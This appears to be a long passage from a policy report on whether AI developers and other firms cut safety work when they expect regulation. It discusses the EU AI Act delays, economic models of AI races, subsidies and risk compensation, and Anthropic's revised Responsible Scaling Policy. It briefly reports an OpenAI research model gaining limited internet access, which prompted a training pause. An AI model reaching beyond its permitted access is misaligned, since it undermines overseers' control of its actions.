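Comparing members of a voluntary program with other firms can miss the effect of a regulatory threat entirely. If a proposed rule would apply to a whole industry, all its firms have a reason to act, whether or not they join the program.

The metal-finishing industry, which plates and coats metal parts, offers a more direct test. EPA proposed limits on wastewater from metal factories in 1995 and a stricter version in 2001. In 1997, it launched a voluntary program that offered metal finishers free audits and technical help. *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) studied 199 facilities, 65 of which belonged to the program.

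The threat of the rule was associated with significant emissions reductions at both member and non-member facilities. Both groups reacted strongly when the threat first appeared and again when it became more severe. Membership led to little or no additional reduction over the whole period, although members made more progress than non-members in later years.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the proposed rule concerned wastewater, while Brouhle and colleagues measured releases to air. They used air releases because about 89% of the facilities reported no releases to surface water. A factory that redesigns its process to reduce water pollution may well reduce air pollution too, but the drop in air emissions could also have had other causes.

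In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule, after its analysis showed that the rule would close half of the industry's independent workshops. The firms had already cut emissions under the threat of a rule that never applied to them. The nuclear operators in an earlier section also expected a government measure that never arrived, but they ended up with crowded spent-fuel pools. A false expectation does less damage when firms expect government to make demands on them than when they expect it to take over the problem.

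### Nuclear operators inspect one another

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened the American nuclear industry. Later that year, the industry's operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experts to inspect plants and grades each one. The heads of the companies learn one another's grades in private, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

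In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained that nuclear plant operators supported the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because a serious accident at any plant could have ended public tolerance for all of them. Even careful companies therefore had reason to worry about careless ones.

The private institute's influence depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close plants as well as on peer pressure. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the company's board to act, and the company replaced its top managers.

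American plants ran more reliably after 1979, but it is hard to say how much the institute contributed, because all operators joined, leaving no comparison group, and the commission tightened its own requirements in the same years. The case does show that competing companies can build a serious inspection system within a few years if they think one company's failure could ruin them all. AI developers have a similar reason to worry about one another, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for everyone.

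### Europe postpones its AI rules

The closest AI case is the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Its strictest requirements for permitted uses apply to high-risk systems, including many that employers use for hiring and banks use for credit scoring. The law describes only in broad terms what providers of these systems must achieve. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to supply the technical detail.

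A provider that follows a harmonised standard also gets legal protection. Once the standard is published in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system built to it complies with the corresponding part of the law. A provider that acts before then may choose the wrong design, and even if it chooses well, it may have to prove its own method is good enough.

The standards are very late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development that month, according to an update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

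The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking their start to the availability of standards and other guidance, with a fixed latest date. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that companies would then not know when their main obligations would begin, which is the problem of movable dates in the example above.

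The final law fixed the dates instead. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, will apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028. The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were all late. Keeping the old date would have risked raising companies' costs significantly.

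TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, denied that the EU was "backing down from the rules". But the law delaying the rules entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline. Until then, companies had to prepare for a date that would probably change or bet on a postponement that was not yet law. Those that prepared on time may decide to wait longer next time.

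### Did AI providers wait?

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that in a public consultation in spring 2025, 77.5% of the companies developing AI named the timetable and the late standards and guidance as their main difficulty with the AI Act. In a later call for evidence, many businesses asked for a postponement. Some wanted a year without penalties, while others wanted the rules to start 6 to 24 months after the standards were ready.

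These answers do not show what the companies were doing in the meantime. A provider could be working hard on safety and still want the standards sooner. Companies also had an interest in stressing the difficulty because they were asking for more time. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE, for example, warned of a "compliance cliff" in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) while lobbying for the delay.

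The Commission also surveyed companies that had promised to follow parts of the law early, and received 44 replies. Three quarters named unclear requirements and lack of guidance as a challenge, and just over half named the late standards. Some companies were therefore acting early even though they faced the same uncertainty as others. But these companies had volunteered, so their replies are weak evidence about companies that had not.

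Almost all the non-governmental organizations that responded to the call for evidence opposed a delay, warning that it would send the wrong signal to companies about to invest in compliance. This implies that the companies would put off investing, which the theory supports, but the organizations were also arguing for a policy.

Trade press comes closest to saying that companies waited. TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) reported that businesses had been waiting for standards that would turn the law's broad requirements into concrete measures. It is unclear whether they had stopped work in the meantime. The article also quotes Guru Sethupathy, a manager at an AI compliance software company, who advised businesses not to treat the delay "as an excuse to wait". The company would profit if they followed this advice.

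The available evidence is therefore consistent with widespread waiting but does not establish it. A difference-in-differences study would be better evidence. It would compare changes in testing budgets around November 2025 at companies covered by the high-risk rules with changes at similar companies outside them. The study would also need to separate spending on safety work from spending on paperwork.

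### Paperwork can wait better than testing

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If it writes its technical documentation now, it may have to rewrite everything when the standard appears. Waiting to write it saves money and probably harms nobody. But whatever the standard requires, the company will need to know whether its software ranks women below equally qualified men, and it can already test for this and fix the problem if it finds one.

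The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish a voluntary template for the plans that the law requires for monitoring products after their release. That is three months before the rules begin to apply to hiring software. A provider can sensibly wait until that deadline to settle the format of its plan, but it has no comparable reason to delay collecting error reports from its customers.

This distinction is sometimes unclear. If a standard specified how to measure unfair treatment, a company that had used another measure would have to repeat some of its tests, though it would lose little of the work it had done to collect test data and repair the worst faults. Writing documentation can also reveal hazards, because engineers have to explain how the system works.

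European privacy law had discouraged some early testing because it generally restricts the use of sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, which companies often need to find out whether a system discriminates. The 2026 law therefore lets providers use such data under strict safeguards to find and correct bias before the high-risk rules apply. Government can thus make early action easier even when it cannot finish the standard on time.

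The theory predicts that firms will wait too long to do engineering work, because most of the harm from waiting falls on other people. A job applicant rejected by faulty software will seldom find out why, let alone claim compensation from the provider. The provider may therefore save money by waiting sixteen months for a standard, even if applicants lose much more than it saves.

The new law also exempts some older systems. If a provider has lawfully put a type of high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design, at which point all the requirements apply. This encourages companies to improve their systems before the deadline but discourages significant improvements afterward. Suppose compliance would cost 100, and a redesign costing 20 would save the provider 50 in harm. The redesign is worth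 doing before the deadline. Afterward, it would cost 120 in total, so the provider keeps the old design.

### Standards for the most capable models

Hiring software is very different from frontier AI, and the postponement did not cover the separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models. It points developers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of legal compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

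Frontier developers probably have less to gain from waiting than a small software company. They can often change a safeguard cheaply when a model runs on their own servers, so a mismatch costs them less. They are also more likely to influence the standard. If a developer can reduce the chance of a mismatch from 50% to 20% by building a safeguard first and showing regulators how it works, the value of waiting in the original example falls from 50 to 20. The 33/50 program loosely fits this pattern. In Innes and Sam's sample, firms that joined averaged about 34,000 employees, compared with 5,000 for those that didn't, although large firms also had more reason to worry about inspectors and lawsuits.

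Developers might still be tempted to wait before building safeguards that are expensive to redo. A developer might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a secure data center to protect its model weights, and could lose much of that money if a later standard required a different layout. Regulators could reduce this risk by settling the physical requirements early and leaving the details of software tests, which are cheaper to change, until later.

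## What do models of AI development predict?

Often one company trains a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it to rank job applicants or answer patients' questions. If the law requires only the second company to make the product safe, the first may leave that work to the second. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule of this kind can make the product less safe than no rule at all.

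### A rule for one company lets another do less

In one model of AI development, a developer trains a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it. The government announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for each company. The companies then agree how to share revenue, the developer invests in safety, and the specialist can add more. Customers pay for safety, so revenue rises in proportion to the final safety level.

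Suppose the companies always split revenue equally, and the model's cost and revenue parameters all equal 1. If the developer brings safety to a and the specialist raises it to b, their profits are

developer: b/2 − a²

specialist: b/2 − (b − a)².

An extra unit of safety earns each company half a unit of revenue and costs it twice the amount it has already added. Without a rule, each company therefore stops after adding 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

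Now suppose the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49. Although the product already exceeds this level, the requirement gives the developer a reason to invest nothing. Without the developer's investment, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.49 itself. This costs the specialist 0.2401 and earns it 0.245, so it complies for a tiny profit. The developer earns 0.245 without doing any safety work, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before.

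| | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1.0 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A drop in safety from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a lower floor can reduce safety more. With a floor of 0.38, the developer earns 0.19 by investing nothing, still slightly more than before, and final safety falls by almost a quarter. Floors below 0.375 change nothing because the developer would earn less by relying on them, and floors above 0.5 raise safety.

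The developer's sudden drop to zero depends on the fixed split. In Laufer and colleagues' proof, the companies learn of the rule first and then choose the split that maximizes their joint profit. The developer's share rises to about 88%, and the developer still brings safety to 0.245, almost as much as without the rule. Final safety is again 0.49, and the rule mainly moves profit from the specialist to the developer. The developer would therefore cut its safety work most where existing contracts prevent the companies from changing the split.

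Laufer and colleagues proved that a harmful floor exists under these conditions:

- safety is the product's only attribute, and revenue rises in proportion to it;
- each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds;
- the rule applies only to the specialist;
- neither company takes all the revenue.

They proved only that at least one weak floor backfires. For products that differ in performance as well as safety, they solved almost 50,000 cases by computer. Floors again backfired when they were slightly below the unregulated level of safety and applied mainly to the specialist.

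The government in this model does no safety work and pays for no harm. The developer relies on the law only to make another company do the work, so the result resembles crowding out between two private firms. This matters when deciding which companies should have safety duties. The European AI Act reduces the risk of such reliance by placing duties on general-purpose models as well as on products such as hiring software.

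In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, competition generally leads the companies that adapt an AI model to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. A weak safety rule on the companies that adapt it could then reduce the supplier's investment even further.

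### A rule that both companies want

With floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1.0 on the specialist, each company adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25. Revenue doubles to 1.0, and each company receives half and keeps 0.25 after costs. Safety also doubles, and each company's profit rises by a third.

The companies cannot reach this outcome through promises alone. If the developer brought safety to 0.5 first, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25, which would earn it 0.3125 but reduce the developer's profit to 0.125. The developer foresees this and stops at 0.25. A law solves the problem by making each company's promise to the other believable. Economists call such a law a commitment device.

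Laufer and colleagues proved that, under the same conditions on costs and revenue, both companies gain if the law raises the developer's floor slightly above what it would do anyway and raises the specialist's floor by twice as much. They suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

A developer may prefer a different law, however. If the companies still split revenue equally, a floor of 1.0 on the specialist alone also doubles safety. The developer then brings safety to about 0.29, just enough for the specialist to break even and stay in business, and earns 0.41 instead of 0.25. A developer that calls for strict rules on AI applications may therefore be asking for a law that raises its profit at its customers' expense.

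These results require customers to pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, a floor could only add to the companies' costs. The model therefore fits products like a hiring tool whose buyers worry about lawsuits better than products that put people who never bought them at risk.

### When outside safety work encourages risk

If a public institute makes AI safer, a laboratory may respond by releasing a more dangerous system. Economists call this risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies in other areas found little or no risk compensation.

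A laboratory can reduce its private safety investment without cutting its safety budget, because that investment also includes delaying releases. It may keep its whole safety team but respond to outside safety improvements by releasing a model earlier.

A simple model shows when the extra risk cancels the benefit. Let S be the amount of safety work that people outside the laboratory have done. The laboratory then chooses how capable a system to release, C, measured by what that capability is worth to the laboratory. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls as capability rises and increases with outside safety work. A catastrophe leaves the laboratory with nothing. Otherwise it has C + k, where k is what it would have if it released nothing. It therefore maximizes

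(C + k)·e^(−C/S).

As capability rises, the laboratory's payoff grows at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and its chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. The laboratory's best choice is C = S − k, where the two rates are equal. If S is smaller than k, the laboratory releases nothing. The table uses k = 1.

| Outside safety work | Capability the laboratory chooses | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe if capability cannot exceed 3 |
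|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 53% |
| 8 | 7 | 58% | 31% |
| 30 | 29 | 62% | 10% |

When outside safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the laboratory triples the capability it releases, and the risk rises from 39% to 53%. If the laboratory had kept its original plans, the risk would have fallen to 22%. The larger release is rational for the laboratory because its expected payoff rises by more than half, but it puts everyone else in greater danger.

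The laboratory more than offsets outsiders' efforts whenever k is positive and capability has no limit. It offsets them exactly if k is zero, meaning that it considers releasing nothing to be just as bad as a catastrophe. The risk then stays at 63% however much outsiders do. It offsets them only partly if it considers releasing nothing to be worse than a catastrophe. The laboratory with the most to lose responds so strongly because it starts out very cautious and therefore has more caution to give up.

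The last column of the table shows why safety work often succeeds in the end. Once a laboratory has little to gain from more capability, it stops taking more risk, and further safety work reduces the danger. Aviation probably followed this path. If aircraft crashed as often as the first prototypes did, almost nobody would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Better safety made mass air travel possible. Later improvements made each flight much safer because passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying.

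For AI, the effect of outside safety work depends a lot on how much fear of accidents is holding developers back. A laboratory that already releases everything it can build as fast as possible has no restraint to give up, so outside safety work helps without making it less careful. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that at least one developer shows some restraint. A safeguard also allows less risk compensation if it is for a model the company was going to release anyway than if it makes the company willing to release a model it had been withholding.

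Overestimating outside safety work can make things worse. Suppose outside safety work is 2, but the laboratory thinks it is 4. It releases a system with capability 3 and expects a 53% risk of catastrophe, while the true risk is 78%. A public test that companies trust too much could have this effect even if the test is useful.

### Faster safety research in a race

The laboratory in that model has no rivals. Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable, while the share for safety stays fixed at 5%.

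Gan took the starting numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the laboratories go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the same speed. But the laboratories would respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, racing faster offset 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

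This offset is much smaller than in the single-laboratory example. One likely reason is that the racing laboratories are already moving fast and cannot speed up much more. Even if they spent 95% of their computing power on capability research, the 18 months would only shrink to 14.6 months.

A common limit on speed does far more. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risk. A risk of 1% a month for a year gives 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least

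N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early helps to win the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, this comes to 0.75% for discounting and for the risk each one imposes on the others, plus 7.5% for the prize. Under a common rule, the laboratories would accept the delay if it reduced hazard by only 0.25%, because none of them would lose ground. A common rule that delayed everyone by at most twelve months would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

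Gan chose κ to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed, so that choice partly determines the size of the prize effect. The calculation still separates help with safety from control of speed. The White House accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so in this model it does not slow the race. The audits could still reduce risk if they improved safety work.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about outside safety research. In their model, two firms develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed that neither controls. There is no danger while both stay at or below the threshold, but above it they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

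Suppose profits would grow by 5% a year if both firms raced, and the threshold rises at one fifth of their top speed. If both stay level with the threshold, their profits grow by only 1% a year. They give up 4 percentage points of growth, so both are better off going slowly only if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 4% a year. If public research made the threshold rise at four fifths of top speed, they would give up only 1 point, and both would be better off going slowly at any risk above about 1% a year.

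Fudenberg and Koh found that at intermediate levels of risk, both firms may go slowly or both may race, because each has reason to race if it expects the other to. Going slowly is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities from each other.

The two papers therefore predict different responses to better safety research. In Gan's model, laboratories that are already racing go even faster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that capability up to some threshold is completely safe and that this threshold rises as research advances. In their model, firms that would otherwise race may slow down to the speed of the threshold, while firms that already keep level with it speed up but stay safe. In the risk-compensation example, every increase in capability adds danger. Developers of frontier AI do not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

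### Cheap computing power

Governments may also help developers by subsidizing computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but may make the system harder to keep safe.

In the model, a developer's odds of not causing a disaster are

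A·X^α·p^(−θ), with p = B·Y^β.

X is the computing power a developer uses for safety, Y is the computing power it uses for performance, and p is the resulting performance. A and B measure how productive each use is, and α and β measure how quickly its results grow. The higher θ is, the more performance undermines safety.

Suppose a subsidy leads a developer to double both kinds of spending. This multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose also that α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 4 to 1. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 83%. If θ is 2, it falls to 74%, even though the developer has doubled its safety spending, because the subsidy also paid for a more dangerous system.

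Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when identical developers compete. Cheaper computing power reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β, and increases it if θ is smaller. Public help that makes computing power cheaper can raise private safety investment and still make an accident more likely.

A subsidy to one developer can also backfire, because its rivals may cut corners on safety to keep up. A very large subsidy has the opposite effect, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can spend heavily on safety without fear of losing. This result assumes that a disaster would hurt the developers and that winning is worth the same however good the winner's system is. If a better system earned more, the favored developer would have a reason to keep improving performance.

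Jensen and colleagues found that even subsidizing the more careful developer often reduced safety when it was only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rival. They tested their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers but did not prove them. They also suggested studying contracts that offer developers cheap computing power in return for an agreed level of safety, which would stop them from using all the help to improve performance.

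### A cautious public competitor

A government could instead build advanced AI itself. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, and any AGI they build is more dangerous.

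According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to develop AGI even though each expects to be worse off once it arrives. They race because a catastrophe would hurt each firm whether or not it took part, so each may as well try to win.

The critical number also determines how giving each firm more resources affects safety. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A subsidy might therefore reduce risk in an industry with two developers but increase it in one with six.

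Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. According to the University of Chicago account, such a project could lead private competitors to be more cautious, just as they would slow down if one of them credibly committed to safety. This is the reverse of crowding out, since public caution increases private caution. The effect depends on the government staying cautious, because a public project that tried to win would be another competitor in the race.

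Gan gives reason to doubt how strongly rivals would respond. When one of three similar laboratories slows down slightly, the other two slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps if it doesn't win. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. A new public laboratory is a different case, but there too rivals' response depends on what they can gain by moving ahead.

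Competition can also make firms wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) showed in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may deploy AI too early to gain an advantage, or wait to learn from its rivals' experience. Early deployment is more likely when the firms use similar technology. If a public project deployed first, private firms might wait to learn from it, which would be sensible if they used the time to improve their own safeguards.

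### Why the models disagree

The models differ in what they assume about the order of decisions, the market for safety and the cost of a disaster to the developer.

| Model | Who decides first | Do customers pay for safety? | Does a disaster hurt the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Government, then the developer, then the specialist | Yes | The model has no disaster |
| Risk compensation | People outside the laboratory | No | Yes |
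| Jensen and colleagues | Whoever sets the price of computing power | Only if safer systems also perform better | Yes |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms choose once | No, the reward is for being first | Yes |
| Gan | Laboratories choose at the same time | No | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms keep reacting to each other | No | Yes |

The backfiring result comes from the order of decisions. The developer can leave work undone because the specialist comes later and has to finish it. Risk compensation likewise requires the laboratory to make its release decisions after it learns about the outside safety work. If the laboratory had already fixed its plans, better safeguards would simply reduce the risk.

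A developer is not always careful to avoid a disaster that would hurt it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the loss from a shared catastrophe is the same whoever causes it, and argues that the loss therefore cancels out of the decision to race. That assumption is reasonable if a rival would build the same dangerous system anyway, but less reasonable if one company's delay lowers the total risk, as it does in Gan's model.

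Certainty matters most for an expected government solution. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, both companies know the rule before they invest. But the equal-split example can also show what happens if they are unsure. Suppose the developer thinks there is a probability q that the floor of 0.49 will apply to the specialist, and the specialist learns the answer before it invests. Once q is above about 8%, the developer does best to invest

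0.25·(1 − q).

If the developer thinks the rule has an even chance of arriving, it invests 0.125, half of what it would invest with no prospect of a rule. If the rule arrives, the specialist brings safety to 0.49. If not, the specialist adds its usual 0.25, and final safety is only 0.375. The possibility of a weak rule can therefore harm safety more than the rule itself. The metal finishers in the previous section cut their emissions because of a rule that never came, but that rule would have applied to them, whereas this developer expects the rule to bind someone else.

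### What could researchers test?

Nobody has fitted any of these models to data. Gan chose numbers to match a scenario, and the other papers use assumed values to illustrate their arguments. The models' estimates of catastrophe risk also can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe the probability of an event that has not happened. Their predictions about companies' behavior are easier to test.

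The European rules for hiring software offer a possible test of backfiring. Researchers could give successive general-purpose models the same job applications and measure how fairly each one ranks the applicants. They could also measure fairness in a similar task that the high-risk rules do not cover. If developers leave the regulated work to specialists, their models' fairness should improve more slowly in hiring than in the other task. Researchers would not need access to company budgets, but the test would have to begin before developers expected the rules. Public concern about hiring could also have the opposite effect and lead developers to work harder on fairness there.

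Researchers could look for risk compensation by studying what companies do when an outside safeguard becomes available for one kind of misuse. Suppose a public institute publishes a much better filter for dangerous biology requests. If companies then relax their restrictions on biology but not on hacking, that would suggest they are using the extra safety to offer more capability. The study would need to last long enough for companies to change their restrictions. If it ended after a month, researchers might see only the filter's benefit.

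Researchers could test the effects of subsidies if a public computing program with too many applicants chose some recipients by lottery. They could compare how much winners and losers spent on safety and on performance, and test the safety of the systems they built. Frontier developers would be unlikely to enter the lottery, so the results would apply mainly to smaller companies.

The effect of competition is harder to isolate. The models predict that a developer will spend less time testing when a rival is close behind. Companies often publish release dates, but outsiders seldom know when testing began. A company may also test for longer because its new AI system is unusually dangerous. A useful first step would be for developers to report how long each system was ready before they released it.

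## Have AI developers held back because they expect government to act?

In some models from the previous section, developers do less safety work when they expect a law or a public body to make AI safer. There is no clear public example of a frontier developer doing this in 2025 or 2026. The closest is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising to adopt some expensive safeguards on its own. But Anthropic mainly blamed competition, and it made the decision when it had come to expect less from government.

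### What would count as evidence

A cut in safety work would be evidence that a company held back because it expected government to act only if its managers said they were relying on a government measure, or if the timing made that clear. Other explanations, such as close competition or a technical dead end, would also have to fit the facts less well.

General Electric came close to this standard in 1977, when it suspended its plan to store more spent nuclear fuel and named the government's new policy as the reason. An AI developer would leave similar evidence if it stopped testing its models for biological weapons risks soon after a government announced a testing institute, and told its board that the institute would do the testing.

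AI companies also publish promises about safeguards they will add later. Whether a company weakens a promise or leaves it unchanged does not prove how its current work compares with what it did before.

### Figures on safety spending

Developers' safety budgets would be better evidence than their promises of whether they have held back. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research computing power used for safety, 6%, covers only one week. Researchers would need the same figure for many months to check whether it fell when federal legislation looked likely and recovered when the legislation stalled.

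In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staffing or investment for its published safety goals. Outsiders would then have a number to check every year.

Companies have been more open about delays. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic's delay lasted at least six weeks. A developer leaving these risks to government would have had little reason to accept either delay. But nobody knows whether the two companies would have waited longer if they had expected no rules.

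### What Anthropic used to promise

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The company promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards matched the risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. These safeguards protect against misuse, and against theft of the model's weights by criminals and other attackers who don't work for a state. If a model could dramatically speed up AI development, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights against states as well. The company believed that the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance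 planning".

Anthropic put an exception to the promise in a footnote. Williams and Freund explain that the company could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent protection. It would then press the US government to regulate. Many readers nevertheless took the policy as a firm commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later revision at Anthropic, accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives his account of the change.

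### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Since version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model could help novices make biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards required | Anthropic will keep ASL-3 or better, whatever rivals do |
| A model could dramatically speed up AI research | Protection against theft by states required | Such protection recommended for the industry; Anthropic promises research into stronger security |
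| The safeguards are not ready | No training or deployment | Delay required only in two cases that depend on competitors |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, so the revision weakened only a promise about the future. Anthropic also went ahead with some of the promised work. It reported on April 2 that it had launched its "moonshot" security projects, which explore unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers (Anthropic, 2026). Launching these projects is much easier than finishing them, but the company had evidently not left the problem entirely to government.

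Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still requires the company to delay in two cases. Both concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it must wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

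These rules apply when Anthropic is far ahead or when everyone is careful. The policy requires no delay in a close race with one careless rival, which is the case people worry about most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but has not promised to.

In its policy, Anthropic prefers that government enforce the industry-wide recommendations. It wrote in both the February and July versions that outside bodies governing all relevant developers would probably do this best. These bodies would decide which companies have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. National regulators could play this role, and auditors or standards bodies could do some of it sooner.

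A law of this kind would make Anthropic's own promise stricter. If the law forced every competitor to adopt strong safeguards, Anthropic would have to match them or delay its models. On paper, at least, the law would increase the company's safety investment instead of crowding it out.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately produce a result that is bad for all. It argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

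Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the announcement of the policy, described three further difficulties: tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the country's political climate was "anti-regulatory", and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone.

Anthropic's quick tests for biological weapons risk, for example, were inconclusive. Its models passed most of them, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but developers release more powerful models before such studies finish. The company had hoped that crossing a danger line would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but it could not clearly show that a line had been crossed.

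On security, Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, whose highest level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations. RAND judged that no one can currently reach SL5 and that doing so will probably require help from national security agencies. A company that fails to reach SL5 is in a similar position to the nuclear operators who could not build a permanent repository by themselves. But the security that Anthropic moved into its recommendations was roughly SL4, one level lower, and RAND's judgment about SL5 does not rule out a company reaching SL4 by spending more or growing more slowly.

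Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect Anthropic's models against state-backed attackers in the time available, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky also felt great pressure to conclude that the models had not reached them, because admitting that they had would have forced the company to stop.

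Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. This differs from the usual description of the race as a coordination problem, in which all the companies would rather slow down together than race. If he is right, voluntary agreements will not be enough, and only a binding rule could slow down the companies that would take advantage of a pause.

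### Deferral, rivals or lost hope?

Anthropic may have made the change because it was leaving state-level security to government, because it was reacting to its rivals, or because it had lost hope that regulation would arrive in time to make its promise practical to keep.

Karnofsky's account of the preparations for the highest safeguards comes closest to describing deferral. The company seemed to have to choose between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual security improvements, made in the hope that the requirements would not apply soon. "A regulation-backed pause" was one thing that could have kept the requirements from applying soon.

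This is weak evidence, however. Slower progress in AI would have brought the same relief, and Karnofsky mentions that possibility too. He also thought the goals were out of reach, which is reason enough not to spend heavily on them. The timing also doesn't fit the idea that Anthropic held back because it expected government to act, since it dropped its promise after concluding that government was moving slowly.

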